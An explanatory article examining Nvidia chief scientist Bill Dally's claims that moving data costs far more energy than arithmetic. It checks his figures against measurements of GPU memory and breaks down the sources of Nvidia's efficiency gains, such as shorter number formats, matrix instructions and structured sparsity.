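# Bill Dally on the energy cost of moving data and the power demands of AI

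## Who is Bill Dally, and what does he claim about energy in computing?

Bill Dally is a computer architect and the chief scientist of Nvidia, the company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) train and run most large AI models. For well over a decade he has argued that computers spend most of their energy on moving data and handling instructions, and very little on arithmetic. He first made this argument about the chips in mobile phones and similar devices, then about supercomputers, and now makes it about AI.

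Dally has spent most of his career getting processors to exchange data quickly. According to Nvidia's biography of him, *William Dally*, he designed a chip at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s that pioneered wormhole routing, which passes a message through a network in small pieces without waiting at each stop for the whole message to arrive. At MIT from 1986 to 1997, he and his team built the J-Machine and the M-Machine, experimental computers whose many processors worked in parallel and could communicate with very little overhead. He then spent twelve years at Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department and worked on the interconnection networks that link the processors of large machines. He joined Nvidia in January 2009. He now leads more than 300 researchers there and helps shape the company's long-term technology strategy, according to a more recent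 profile, Applied Materials' *Bill Dally*.

Dally therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Nvidia sells GPUs, and an argument that conventional processors waste energy is also an argument for buying GPUs. eWeek's *Nvidia Exec* reported on a Forbes column of April 2010 in which he argued that the energy needs of Intel's and AMD's processors had brought Moore's Law to its limit, and that GPUs were the way forward. His slides for a National Academies workshop on AI's electricity use, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), placed research results beside a claim of 25-fold better energy efficiency for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He and his Stanford group had published the argument that conventional processors waste energy in July 2008, six months before he joined Nvidia, though he was then also chairman and chief technology officer of Stream Processors, a company he had co-founded.

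### Energy, power and the cost of distance

Energy is an amount, in joules. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. For a chip that carries out operations at a steady rate, the two are linked by a simple product:

power = energy per operation × operations per second

All the energy that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so cooling limits how much power the chip can use. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put the limit at about 130 watts for an air-cooled processor and a few watts for a phone, since people do not want to hold a hot one. A chip at its limit can do more operations per second only if each operation takes less energy. In *Efficient Embedded Computing*, Dally, Balfour, Black-Shaffer and colleagues (2008) calculated the energy available per operation in a 3G phone. Its receiver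 had to perform up to 40 billion operations a second on about one watt, which leaves 25 picojoules for each. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule, and a femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of a picojoule.

The most important operation in AI is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, each of which is a long series of multiply-adds. Before the hardware can perform a multiply-add, it has to fetch the two numbers and the instruction for what to do with them.

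Processors get their data from a hierarchy of memories. Registers hold a handful of numbers next to the arithmetic units. SRAM, fast memory on the processor chip, holds kilobytes to megabytes, often as caches that keep copies of recently used data. DRAM is larger and denser and sits on separate chips. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM beside the processor.

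Each step outward offers more room but takes more energy per access, mainly because the wires get longer. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage, and capacitance grows with length. In the designs that Dally and colleagues studied in 2008, reading a 32-bit number took 1.3 pJ from a set of four registers, 17 pJ from a set of forty, and 107 pJ from an 8-kilobyte cache. Engineers therefore try to keep data near where it is used (locality) and to perform many operations on each piece of data they fetch (reuse).

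### Why energy became the limit

For about three decades chip designers had a way around the heat problem. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues described what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its supply voltage with it, by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation of chips. Capacitance falls by κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the energy of each switching event falls by κ³, or about 2.7 times. Meanwhile κ² as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch κ times as fast. The power of the chip stays where it was:

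κ² (more transistors) × κ (faster switching) × 1/κ³ (less energy per switch) = 1

Each new generation therefore had twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. Real processors did run hotter over time, because designers raised clock rates faster than the rule allowed, but the rule was the main reason computers could still be cooled.

Dennard scaling ended in the 2000s, when supply voltages stopped falling because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, only the capacitance still shrinks, and the energy per switch falls by κ instead of κ³. Dally's numbers fit this closely. In remarks published by insideHPC, he said the gain in performance per watt from each generation had dropped from 2.8 times to about 1.3 times. His Nvidia colleague Stephen Keckler used 1.4 in a talk, and Keckler (2011) estimated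 that over a decade chips would fall 32 times short of what continued Dennard scaling would have given, losing a factor of two in each of five generations. Outside Nvidia, Kogge (2011) dated the flattening of processor clock rates to 2004 and attributed it to power limits.

From then on, most of any large gain in efficiency had to come from chip design, so designers needed to know where the energy went.

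### From instructions to data

In the 2008 paper, Dally and colleagues examined energy use in one kind of processor, the small, simple type that goes into phones and cameras. A chip with its function fixed in hardware needed about 5 pJ per operation, while an efficient programmable processor needed about 250 pJ and a popular laptop processor 20,000 pJ. The hardwired and programmable chips had much the same arithmetic circuits, so the difference in energy between them came from everything around those circuits.

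| Where the energy goes | Share | For every 10 pJ of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction supply | 42% | 70 pJ |
| Clock and control logic | 24% | 40 pJ |
| Data supply (cache and pipeline registers) | 17% | 28 pJ |
| Register file | 11% | 18 pJ |
| Arithmetic | 6% | 10 pJ |

The paper itself has four categories and gives a single figure of 28% for data supply. Keckler showed the five-part version in 2011, and Dally used it again a few years later in *Throughput Computing*. The split is consistent with the original data, in which the register file accounts for 41% of data supply energy.

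Of the 6% of energy that went to arithmetic, the processor spent only 59% on calculations that the program called for, so useful arithmetic took about 3.5% of the total. The rest of the arithmetic energy went to bookkeeping, such as counting loops and working out memory addresses.

The Stanford group then designed a processor, ELM, to reduce the two supply costs. It kept short loops of instructions in a small set of registers, which cut the energy of reading an instruction bit from 3.4 pJ to 0.1 pJ, and it put four registers at the input of each arithmetic unit. The group kept the arithmetic operations comparable to make the test fair. ELM was 23 times as efficient as the conventional embedded processor and needed 1.5 to 3 times the energy of hardwired circuits. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, at least for the signal-processing and media routines in question, which run small loops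 over and over. The group warned that server software reuses its instructions far less.

Instruction supply was the largest item in this account, followed by data, whose two rows in the table add up to 28%. In his later slides, Dally compared the embedded chip with a high-performance processor, the Alpha 21264, for which a 2003 analysis attributed 4% of the energy to arithmetic, 5% to data supply and 14% to the register file. Both breakdowns support the view that arithmetic uses a small share of the energy, but they support the view that moving data uses most of it only if instructions are counted as data too.

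Dally's emphasis changed soon after he moved to Nvidia. In *The Future of GPU Computing*, Dally (2009) said that chips are power limited and that "most power is spent moving data". By his figures, a 64-bit multiply-add took 50 pJ and moving a 64-bit number took 25 pJ per millimetre. Moving a number across a chip 20 millimetres wide therefore took as much energy as ten multiply-adds, and moving it off the chip took as much as twenty. Such a chip could fit 4,000 arithmetic units. At the 1.5 gigahertz he assumed, they would draw 300 watts for arithmetic alone, and fetching one number from the far side of the chip for every operation would add 3,000 watts. These estimates rest on energy figures for single operations, and the slides contain no measured breakdown of a whole GPU's power use.

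The context was the race to build an exascale supercomputer, one that performs a billion billion operations a second. In *The Challenge of Future High-Performance Computing*, an undated lecture abstract, Dally wrote that this would require a hundredfold cut in energy per operation. He expected a factor of 4 from better semiconductors and wanted the remaining factor of 25 from architecture and circuits, with data movement as a main target. In the *Throughput Computing* slides, from about 2014, he calculated that 50,000 chips packed with arithmetic units could reach exascale on 10 megawatts, half the 20-megawatt budget, if they did nothing but arithmetic. He identified the real difficulty as overhead, the energy used to handle instructions, and locality, the energy used to move data.

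Data movement grew in importance for two reasons. First, GPUs can spread the energy overhead of one instruction over many operations, and Nvidia has since increased this effect so much that Dally now puts instruction overhead at about 11%. Second, the energy needed for arithmetic fell faster than the energy needed to send data over wires. In the same slides, Dally expected the energy of a 64-bit multiply-add to fall from 50 pJ to 7.6 pJ between two generations of chips, a factor of more than six, while the energy of sending 256 bits over 10 millimetres would fall only from 310 pJ to 174 pJ.

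AI widened the gap between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to move data, because neural networks tolerate very imprecise numbers, and arithmetic on such numbers takes little energy. *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally* (Edwards, 2018) reports that at a symposium in June 2018 he described arithmetic for neural networks at 10 fJ per operation and concluded that "It becomes all about moving the data around." In *On the Model of Computation* (Dally and Vishkin), a debate with the computer scientist Uzi Vishkin published four years later, Dally argued that the theory programmers use to compare algorithms should account for the distance data travels, since nearly all the energy of a memory access goes into communication. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, his advice for saving energy in AI was "Don't move the data" (Computer Weekly, 2026). He estimated there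 that fetching the data for a 4-bit multiply-add from external memory takes about 1,000 times the energy of the operation itself.

### Three separate claims

Dally's statements over these years contain three different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

One claim is that moving a single number takes more energy than calculating with it. The ratio of movement energy to calculation energy means little unless the distance and number format are specified. It is huge for a 4-bit multiply-add with data from external memory, but below one for a 64-bit multiply-add with data from the next register.

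Another is about shares: data movement takes most of the energy that a machine uses. Whether it does depends on the price ratio and also on reuse. If fetching a number takes energy M, a multiply-add takes C, and the chip performs r multiply-adds for each number it fetches, then, leaving instructions and control aside,

share of movement = M / (M + r × C)

Suppose that M is 1,000 times C. With no reuse (r = 1), movement takes 99.9% of the energy. Moving the data takes the same energy at higher r, but more operations share it, so movement takes half of the total at r = 1,000 and about 9% at r = 10,000.

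In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026) at the National University of Singapore, Dally told students that moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. He also showed them an energy breakdown of an experimental AI chip from his own laboratory, in which arithmetic used most of the energy. Both can be true because his team had arranged the chip's calculations to reuse data heavily. Arithmetic's share also depends on which parts of the machine are included and what counts as movement. In the lecture, Dally counted every memory read as movement, even inside the chip. According to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), when asked about clusters of GPUs at the 2024 workshop, he said that communication was efficient enough that computation accounted for most of the energy demand.

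Dally's remaining claim is that, across AI as a whole, gains in efficiency can offset the growth in demand for computing. Total energy is the number of operations people want multiplied by the energy each one takes, so a full offset requires efficiency to rise as fast as demand. Dally worded the claim in two ways in his 2024 slides. In one heading he describes the increase in demand as "offset" by efficiency, but in his conclusion it is "partially offset", a much weaker claim because it allows total energy use to keep growing. He counts gains of every kind, including shorter number formats and smaller models, so the claim does not depend entirely on what he says about data movement. It also depends on how much more computing people will buy once each operation costs less, which can't be determined by measuring a chip. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, and it can cancel some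 or all of a saving.

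## How much more energy does moving data take than calculating with it?

According to Dally's figures, fetching two 32-bit numbers from main memory takes 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. He gave this ratio in Dally and Vishkin, the 2022 debate on how to compare algorithms, along with energy figures for moving data shorter distances. In the table below, every row after the first is for 64 bits, the combined size of the two numbers in one addition. The last two columns are calculated by dividing his figures.

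| Operation | Energy | Energy per bit | Multiple of a 32-bit add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.02 pJ (20 fJ) | – | 1 |
| Read from an 8-kilobyte SRAM | 0.64 pJ | 0.01 pJ | 32 |
| Move 1 mm across the chip | 1.9 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 95 |
| Read from a 256-megabyte SRAM | 58 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 2,900 |
| Move 40 mm, from corner to corner of a chip | 77 pJ | 1.2 pJ | 3,850 |
| Send off the chip | 320 pJ | 5 pJ | 16,000 |
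| Fetch from main memory (DRAM) | 1,300 pJ | 20 pJ | 64,000 |

The ratio of energy spent moving data to energy spent calculating depends mostly on how far the data travels. Moving data takes 0.03 pJ per bit per millimetre, so moving the two inputs a hundredth of a millimetre uses as much energy as the add itself. The ratio also depends on the operation, and an integer add uses about the least energy of anything a processor does. Dally puts a 16-bit multiply-add at 160 fJ, and the ratio falls to 4,000 when both of its inputs come from main memory.

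### Why reading memory is mostly moving data

Dally treats a memory access as a form of data movement because nearly all the energy of reading a large SRAM goes into moving the address and the data. Engineers build a large SRAM out of many small blocks. By Dally's figures, reading 64 bits from one 8-kilobyte block takes 0.64 pJ. In a 256-megabyte memory, the address has to travel about 15 mm to reach the right block, and the data has to travel 15 mm back. The whole read takes 58 pJ, of which the 30 mm of wire accounts for 57.4 pJ, or 99%. This is a calculation from the energy needed to send bits over wire, and Dally does not present it as a measurement of a real memory.

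He says much the same about DRAM. According to Computer Weekly, he said at GTC that most of the energy of a DRAM read goes into carrying the bit from where it was stored to the GPU's pins. *RPU* (2026), a design study for a processor that runs language models, supports this with a figure of 0.18 pJ per bit for activating a row of memory cells, about 5% of the reported total of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. The share is this low when the processor reads long runs of neighbouring data, because many bits share one activation. Scattered reads use more activation energy per bit.

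Dally's rule of thumb for the memory hierarchy, which he calls the order of magnitude rule of locality, is that each level takes about ten times as much energy to access as the one before. In a third-party transcript of his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, he says fetching a word takes 5 pJ from a small SRAM, 50 pJ from an SRAM spread over the whole chip, and ten times that from off the chip. His 2022 figures fit the rule loosely, increasing by factors of about 90 and 22 between levels.

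Measurements on a real GPU show energy rising by less than a factor of ten per level of memory. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) modelled the energy use of language models with published measurements from the A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2020. The A100 uses 1.6 pJ per bit to access the memory beside its arithmetic units, 4.7 pJ for the cache that the whole chip shares, and 13.1 pJ for HBM. Each level takes about three times as much energy as the last. These figures include the energy the GPU spends on handling the access, which probably narrows the gaps.

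### What locality can save

Dally worked through two examples in the 2022 article. One is a sum over a large table of numbers, stored on 16 processor chips in a four-by-four array. Each chip is 16 mm wide and has 256 cores, and each core sits in the middle of its own 2 megabytes of SRAM. If every core adds up the numbers in its own memory, each read involves 1 mm of travel and takes 1.9 pJ. The cores then combine their partial sums, which takes almost no extra energy per number because each core has already added about 260,000 numbers.

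Suppose instead that the numbers and the work are scattered at random. Two random points on a 16 mm chip are on average 10.7 mm apart along the grid of wires, so a round trip is 21.3 mm and takes 41 pJ. Fifteen reads in sixteen go to a different chip. Those need another 640 pJ to travel between chips and another 41 pJ on the far side:

41 + 15/16 × (640 + 41) ≈ 680 pJ per read

Dally gives the ratio between the two arrangements as 354, which follows from his numbers if the unrounded wire energy is 1.92 pJ per millimetre. Later in the same article he gives it as 230, which doesn't follow from those numbers. A cache would not help the scattered version, because the program uses each number only once.

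The other example comes from training neural networks. Training needs the output values of each layer twice, once on the way forward and again when it works out how to adjust the weights. A chip without room for these values can send them to external memory and read them back, or it can calculate them again. By Dally's prices, writing and reading one 16-bit value takes 640 pJ. Recalculating it takes one multiply-add, at 0.16 pJ, for each of the n values in the layer before. The costs are equal when

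n × 0.16 pJ = 640 pJ, so n = 4,000

Recalculating a layer of 256 values takes 41 pJ, about a sixteenth of the energy of storing it. A programmer who only counted steps would choose to store the layer, because storing takes n steps and recalculating takes n².

The result depends on where the weights are. Dally's 0.16 pJ covers the multiply-add but not fetching the weight. Reading a 16-bit weight from an adjacent 8-kilobyte SRAM takes another 0.16 pJ by his figures, which halves the break-even point to 2,000. If each weight has to come from external memory for a single use, recalculating never saves energy for a layer of any realistic size. Large models also have layers much wider than 256. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 64 A100s training Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found that doubling the GPUs' memory capacity cut energy use by 28%, partly because the GPUs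 no longer had to recalculate these values.

### Dally's cost model and Vishkin's objection

Dally wanted the theory of algorithms to reflect these costs. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by counting steps, using the RAM (random-access machine) model for a single processor and the PRAM model for many processors working in parallel. In both models, an add and a fetch from anywhere in memory each take one step, so the local and the scattered sum count as equally good.

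His replacement, the parallel explicit communication model (PECM), gives every processor and memory a location. Arithmetic still counts as one unit, but a memory operation counts in proportion to the distance between the processor and the memory. On a chip, that distance is the horizontal plus the vertical distance, since wires run along a grid. A trip between chips counts as extra distance, and by his figures leaving a chip is equivalent to about 170 mm of wire.

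Vishkin, a founder of the theory of parallel algorithms, replied in the same issue. He agreed that Dally had made a strong case for optimising around hardware costs, and he accepted PECM for accelerators and for specialised routines that run often enough to justify the effort. But he objected to imposing it on programmers in general. He thought the main problem with parallel processors was that too few people can program them, and that having to track where data sits would make this worse. He argued that hardware designers face a "parallel programming wall" as well as the energy wall. He also knew of no demonstrated success of PECM in general-purpose programming.

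Vishkin also had a stake. According to the University of Maryland's *Professor Uzi Vishkin Featured in Communications of the ACM Magazine*, his evidence was XMT, a computer based on the PRAM model. He had invented XMT and prototyped it with 16 graduate students. His objection concerns programmers' time, so it does not affect the energy figures. It also applies less to AI than to most software, because most of a neural network's computing time is used by a few matrix routines that specialists write once for everyone else to use. Vishkin accepted Dally's model for this kind of case.

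### Are the prices right?

Dally's energy figure for DRAM is older than his figure for the add. Engineers still use a table that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014, which gives the energy per operation for 45-nanometre chips. Vivienne Sze of MIT reproduced it on a slide for the National Academies. It lists 0.1 pJ for a 32-bit add, 3.7 pJ for a 32-bit floating-point multiply, 5 pJ for reading 32 bits from an 8-kilobyte SRAM and 640 pJ for reading 32 bits from DRAM. The DRAM figure works out to 20 pJ per bit, the same as Dally's. With Horowitz's numbers, fetching two inputs from DRAM takes 12,800 times the energy of adding them. Dally's ratio is five times higher only because his add takes a fifth of the energy.

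The energy needed to access ordinary DRAM seems to have stayed the same since Horowitz's table. Google's engineers updated the table for 7-nanometre chips in 2021, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) reports the results. Arithmetic took about a third as much energy as before, while a 64-bit access to DRAM still took 1,300 pJ. The same access to HBM took only 250 to 450 pJ, or 4 to 7 pJ per bit.

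Other estimates for modern memory fall in or near that range. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a DRAM access at about 5 pJ per bit. They put sending a bit across a chip at 0.6 pJ, which matches Dally's figure for 20 mm of wire, and sending it off the chip at 1 to 10 pJ, a range that includes his figure of 5 pJ. The best direct measurement comes from Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*. They tested three Nvidia H200 GPUs with a program that read from memory as fast as it could. The memory drew 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. The team expects little change from the next generation, HBM4, which they modelled at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit.

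Once a bit leaves the memory, moving it across the GPU takes more energy. Of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit, the memory uses 4.6 pJ and handling the data on the GPU uses the other 8.5 pJ. *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, by Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), uses a total of 11.7 pJ per bit for the newer H100. Both papers take their figures from one set of measurements, by Antepara and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate measurements. The A100 figures have some further support, because Karfakis and colleagues used them to predict the energy of 127 runs on a single GPU, without fitting to those runs, and were off by about 4% on average. For an AI chip, then, Dally's 20 pJ is about three times too high if one counts only the memory, and less than twice too high if one also counts handling the data on the GPU.

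The same measurements show how much energy arithmetic takes on a working GPU. An H100 uses 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation, so a multiply-add, which is two operations, takes 1.04 pJ. Fetching one 16-bit number from HBM takes 187 pJ, 180 times as much. On the A100 the ratio is 150. These ratios are far below 64,000 because a multiply-add is more work than an integer add, and because the measured energy includes circuits around the arithmetic.

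The ratio is far smaller on a conventional processor. Dally notes in the 2022 article that a CPU's overhead raises the energy of an add instruction to 80 pJ, although the add itself takes only 20 fJ. He rounds the energy of a fetch to 1.2 nanojoules, which is only 15 times as much as the instruction takes. The full gap appears only on chips that remove most of the overhead, as accelerators do and as GPUs do for matrix arithmetic.

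The ratio of 1,000 Dally gave at GTC is for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. He put the multiply-add at 10 fJ, which makes the fetch about 10 pJ. That looks too low, because measurements of HBM imply that fetching a single 4-bit number takes between 27 pJ (memory only) and 47 pJ (the whole trip). His figure for the arithmetic may also be too low. Dally says the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the number of bits, which would reduce the H100's 1.04 pJ to 65 fJ at 4 bits. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 400 to nearly 5,000, and 1,000 is a reasonable round number for it.

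### From the price of a fetch to its share of the energy

Sze put the heading "Data Movement Dominates Energy Consumption" above Horowitz's table. Energy figures for individual operations and fetches can't establish that alone, because data movement's share of the total also depends on how many times each fetched value is used. The table in this section compares Dally's 4-bit figures with 16-bit figures measured on the H100. It gives the energy per multiply-add, which is the arithmetic energy plus the fetch energy divided by the number of uses. The fetch's share is in brackets.

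| Multiply-adds per number fetched | Dally's prices, 4-bit | H100 prices, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 fJ (99.9%) | 188 pJ (99.4%) |
| 100 | 110 fJ (91%) | 2.9 pJ (64%) |
| 1,000 | 20 fJ (50%) | 1.2 pJ (15%) |
| 10,000 | 11 fJ (9%) | 1.06 pJ (2%) |

Language models work at both ends of this table. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole input at once, so the GPU can fetch a weight once and use it for every token. With an input of 1,000 tokens, each weight is used about 1,000 times per fetch. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. The GPU then has to read all the weights for every token, and for a single user it performs one multiply-add with each weight.

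By Dally's figures, decode for a single user takes about 1 joule per token in a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights. Prefill with 1,000 tokens takes 2 millijoules per token, 500 times less, for the same number of useful multiply-adds. Companies that run these models narrow the gap by batching, which means handling many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. With 100 users at a time, decode takes 11 millijoules per token. Batching doesn't save energy on fetching the KV cache, the stored record of each user's conversation, because every user has their own. Batching also makes each user wait longer for the next token.

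This calculation ignores some arithmetic that real GPUs waste in decode. Their matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size and fill the unused part of a block with zeros. When Karfakis and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with small batches, the GPU performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. The padding and the on-chip data traffic it caused took up to 20.5% of the energy, excluding idle power. Fetching weights still uses the most energy in that situation, but arithmetic and on-chip traffic take much more than the 1% that the simple formula leaves for them.

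In the H200 measurements, the HBM drew 248 watts, or about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt power budget, even with a program written to read as fast as possible. The memory chips alone therefore can't account for most of the energy of a GPU running at full power, but data movement as a whole might. At the H100's figure of 11.7 pJ per bit for the whole trip, the same traffic would take about 420 watts, or 60% of the budget. This is a rough estimate, since it applies one GPU's figure to another.

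For processors in general, Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis that attributed about half of switching power to wires, and they think the share has grown since. But wires run inside the arithmetic circuits too, so this figure covers more than what Dally means by data movement.

The clearest case of arithmetic taking the largest share of energy is the experimental AI chip whose energy chart Dally showed in Singapore. The rest went to four kinds of memory access and to data movement itself, and he did not mention external memory among the parts. The chart is evidence of what a specialised chip can achieve on suitable work, but it is weak evidence about a GPU's energy use during decode.

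Dally credited such results to tiling, which means dividing the matrices into blocks and ordering the work so that each block stays in a small nearby memory until the chip has finished with it. For an accelerator called Magnet, his group compared designs that kept the weights, the inputs or the outputs in place. They settled on one that keeps the weights in place and, to some extent, the outputs. The prototype reached about 100 trillion operations per second per watt, or 10 fJ per operation, on 4-bit numbers with half of the inputs set to zero.

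## What has made Nvidia's chips more efficient, and what does Dally think can still be gained?

At the National Academies workshop in November 2024, Dally credited most of the gains in Nvidia's chips to shorter number formats and larger instructions, and little to better manufacturing. By his figures, a single Nvidia chip's performance at inference (running a trained model) rose 5,000-fold in twelve years, and its energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold. A year earlier, in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) had reported a 1,000-fold gain in performance over ten years. The table compares the factors he listed on each occasion.

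| Source of the gain | 2023 list, up to the H100 | 2024 list, up to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

If performance rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, the newest chip must draw about four times as much power as the oldest. Die size accounts for a factor of two in the performance gain. The B200, a GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the factory can make, and the second die increases power use as well as performance. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of this in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the gain in efficiency, so part of that performance probably came from running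 each die at higher power. Power per chip has kept rising. The H100 draws 700 watts, and Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, estimated 1,800 watts for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Manufacturing contributed only a factor of three, although the process name went from 28 nanometres to 4, which suggests a factor of seven. Dally explained in the lecture that these names are "a little bit made up" and that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Dally, Turakhia and Han reported in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (2020) that making a chip's features 30% smaller had recently cut the energy of its logic by only 10 to 20%, while the energy of communication hardly changed.

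### What the 5,000-fold gain measures

Dally's chart shows peak arithmetic rates, and the arithmetic gets less precise from left to right. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The B200 can perform 20,000 trillion a second, but on 4-bit numbers and only if half of the weights are zero.

The gain is much smaller if the number format stays the same. At 16 bits and without sparsity, the P100 of 2016 reached 21 trillion operations a second and the H100 about 990 trillion, a 47-fold gain. The chart shows a fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200. At 8 bits, that gain is 2.5-fold, from 4,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second, or 1.25-fold per die.

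Shorter numbers still save energy where a model works equally well with them, and many models do. But the 1,250-fold gain applies to arithmetic, and in decode for a single user most of the energy goes into reading weights. Reading a 32-bit weight from ordinary DRAM takes 640 pJ, at 20 pJ per bit. An NVFP4 weight takes up 4.5 bits, including its share of a scale factor, and reading it from HBM takes about 31 pJ at the 6.9 pJ per bit measured on the H200, a 20-fold saving.

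How close a chip gets to its peak rate also depends on its software. Dally says six months of software tuning alone made the H100 between 2.5 and 3 times as fast on MLPerf, an independent benchmark.

### Shorter numbers

The energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 1,024 combinations and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64, so the 32-bit multiplication should use 16 times as much energy. In Horowitz's table of energy figures, the ratio for whole numbers is 15.5, with 3.1 pJ for a 32-bit multiplication and 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit one. The energy of an addition grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

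By this rule, going from 32 bits to 4 should save a factor of 64. Dally lists a factor of 32 because the last step, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled the B200's peak rate. One likely reason is that the chip also has to move numbers, which takes energy in proportion to their length, so halving the length halves that energy rather than quartering it.

### One instruction, many operations

Dally estimates that each GPU instruction has an overhead of about 30 pJ, including fetching the numbers it works on, regardless of how much work it does. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that each do more work. The table uses his energy figures, which are for 45-nanometre chips. The last two columns are calculated from them.

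| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add (HFMA) | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-adds (HDP4A) | 8 | 6 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication (HMMA) | 128 | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.1 pJ |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication (IMMA) | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 16% | 0.19 pJ |

The HMMA instruction, which arrived in 2017 with the V100, multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. Nvidia markets the circuits that do this as tensor cores. Per operation, HMMA takes about a fourteenth of the energy of a single multiply-add, close to the factor of 12.5 in Dally's list. IMMA takes even less, mostly because it uses 8-bit numbers.

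Dally's slide gives the overhead as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but the first two are percentages of the arithmetic energy (30 / 1.5 = 20) and the last two are percentages of the total (30 / 140 = 21%). As percentages of the arithmetic energy, the last two figures, which are for the matrix instructions, would be 27% and 19%. The 2020 article confirms this reading. In it, Dally and colleagues estimated that arithmetic takes 77% of the energy of an HMMA instruction and 87% of that of an IMMA. They based these estimates on Horowitz's table and did not measure a GPU.

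This source of savings is almost used up. If overhead is now 11% of the total, as Dally says, removing all of it would improve efficiency by only 12%. The 2020 article used the same reasoning to argue that a dedicated AI processor such as Google's TPU could be at most 23% more efficient than a GPU at 16-bit matrix multiplication and 13% at 8-bit. It added that this limit covers only the multiplication, and that a dedicated chip may handle data more efficiently.

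Nvidia can still enlarge the blocks that its matrix circuits work on. Patel and colleagues believe these grew from 32 by 32 in the H100's generation to 64 by 64 in Blackwell, and expected they might reach 128 by 128 in Rubin. Larger blocks need less control and reuse data more, but they are harder to program and waste more arithmetic when a small batch fills only part of a block.

### Setting half of the weights to zero

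Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and removing them barely affects the output. Dally and his colleague Song Han showed about a decade ago that most connections could be removed without loss of accuracy. But the remaining weights are then irregularly spaced, and matrix circuits depend on a regular flow of numbers.

Nvidia's solution, structured sparsity, allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. An engineer sets the smallest weights in each group to zero and retrains the network so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores the remaining weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. It then multiplies two pairs of numbers instead of four, in a regular pattern. All of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the A100 of 2020 can do this, and it doubles their peak rate.

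Few customers may use this kind of sparsity. Patel and colleagues, who are industry analysts, write that Nvidia bases its headline figures on it although "no one uses" it, and that the real rate is the one without it. They give no survey to support this. If they are right, the practical gains are half those Dally describes, or about 2,500-fold in performance and 625-fold in efficiency.

Structured sparsity also saves less on memory traffic as numbers get shorter. There are six ways to choose which two of four weights to keep, so recording the choice takes at least three bits. Four 16-bit weights shrink by nearly half, from 64 bits to about 35, but four 4-bit weights shrink only from 16 bits to 11.

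At Hot Chips, Dally said "We're not done with sparsity," according to *Wide Horizons*, Merritt's article on Nvidia's blog. He would like to remove more weights and also exploit zeros in the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next.

Dally told the Singapore audience that he had published numerous papers on ways to exploit sparsity that turned out to be bad ideas. One of them, a chip named SCNN, multiplied all the non-zero weights by all the non-zero activations and then worked out where each product belonged. This meant sorting the products, which are the longest numbers in the calculation because multiplying two 4-bit numbers gives an 8-bit result. Adding them into scattered places in memory also took a lot of energy. Computer Weekly reported that at GTC in 2026 he said irregular patterns generally need more control and data routing, which use up the savings. Coarser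 sparsity has been more successful. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only some of their parts for each token, and those parts remain regular.

### More from four bits, and fewer than four

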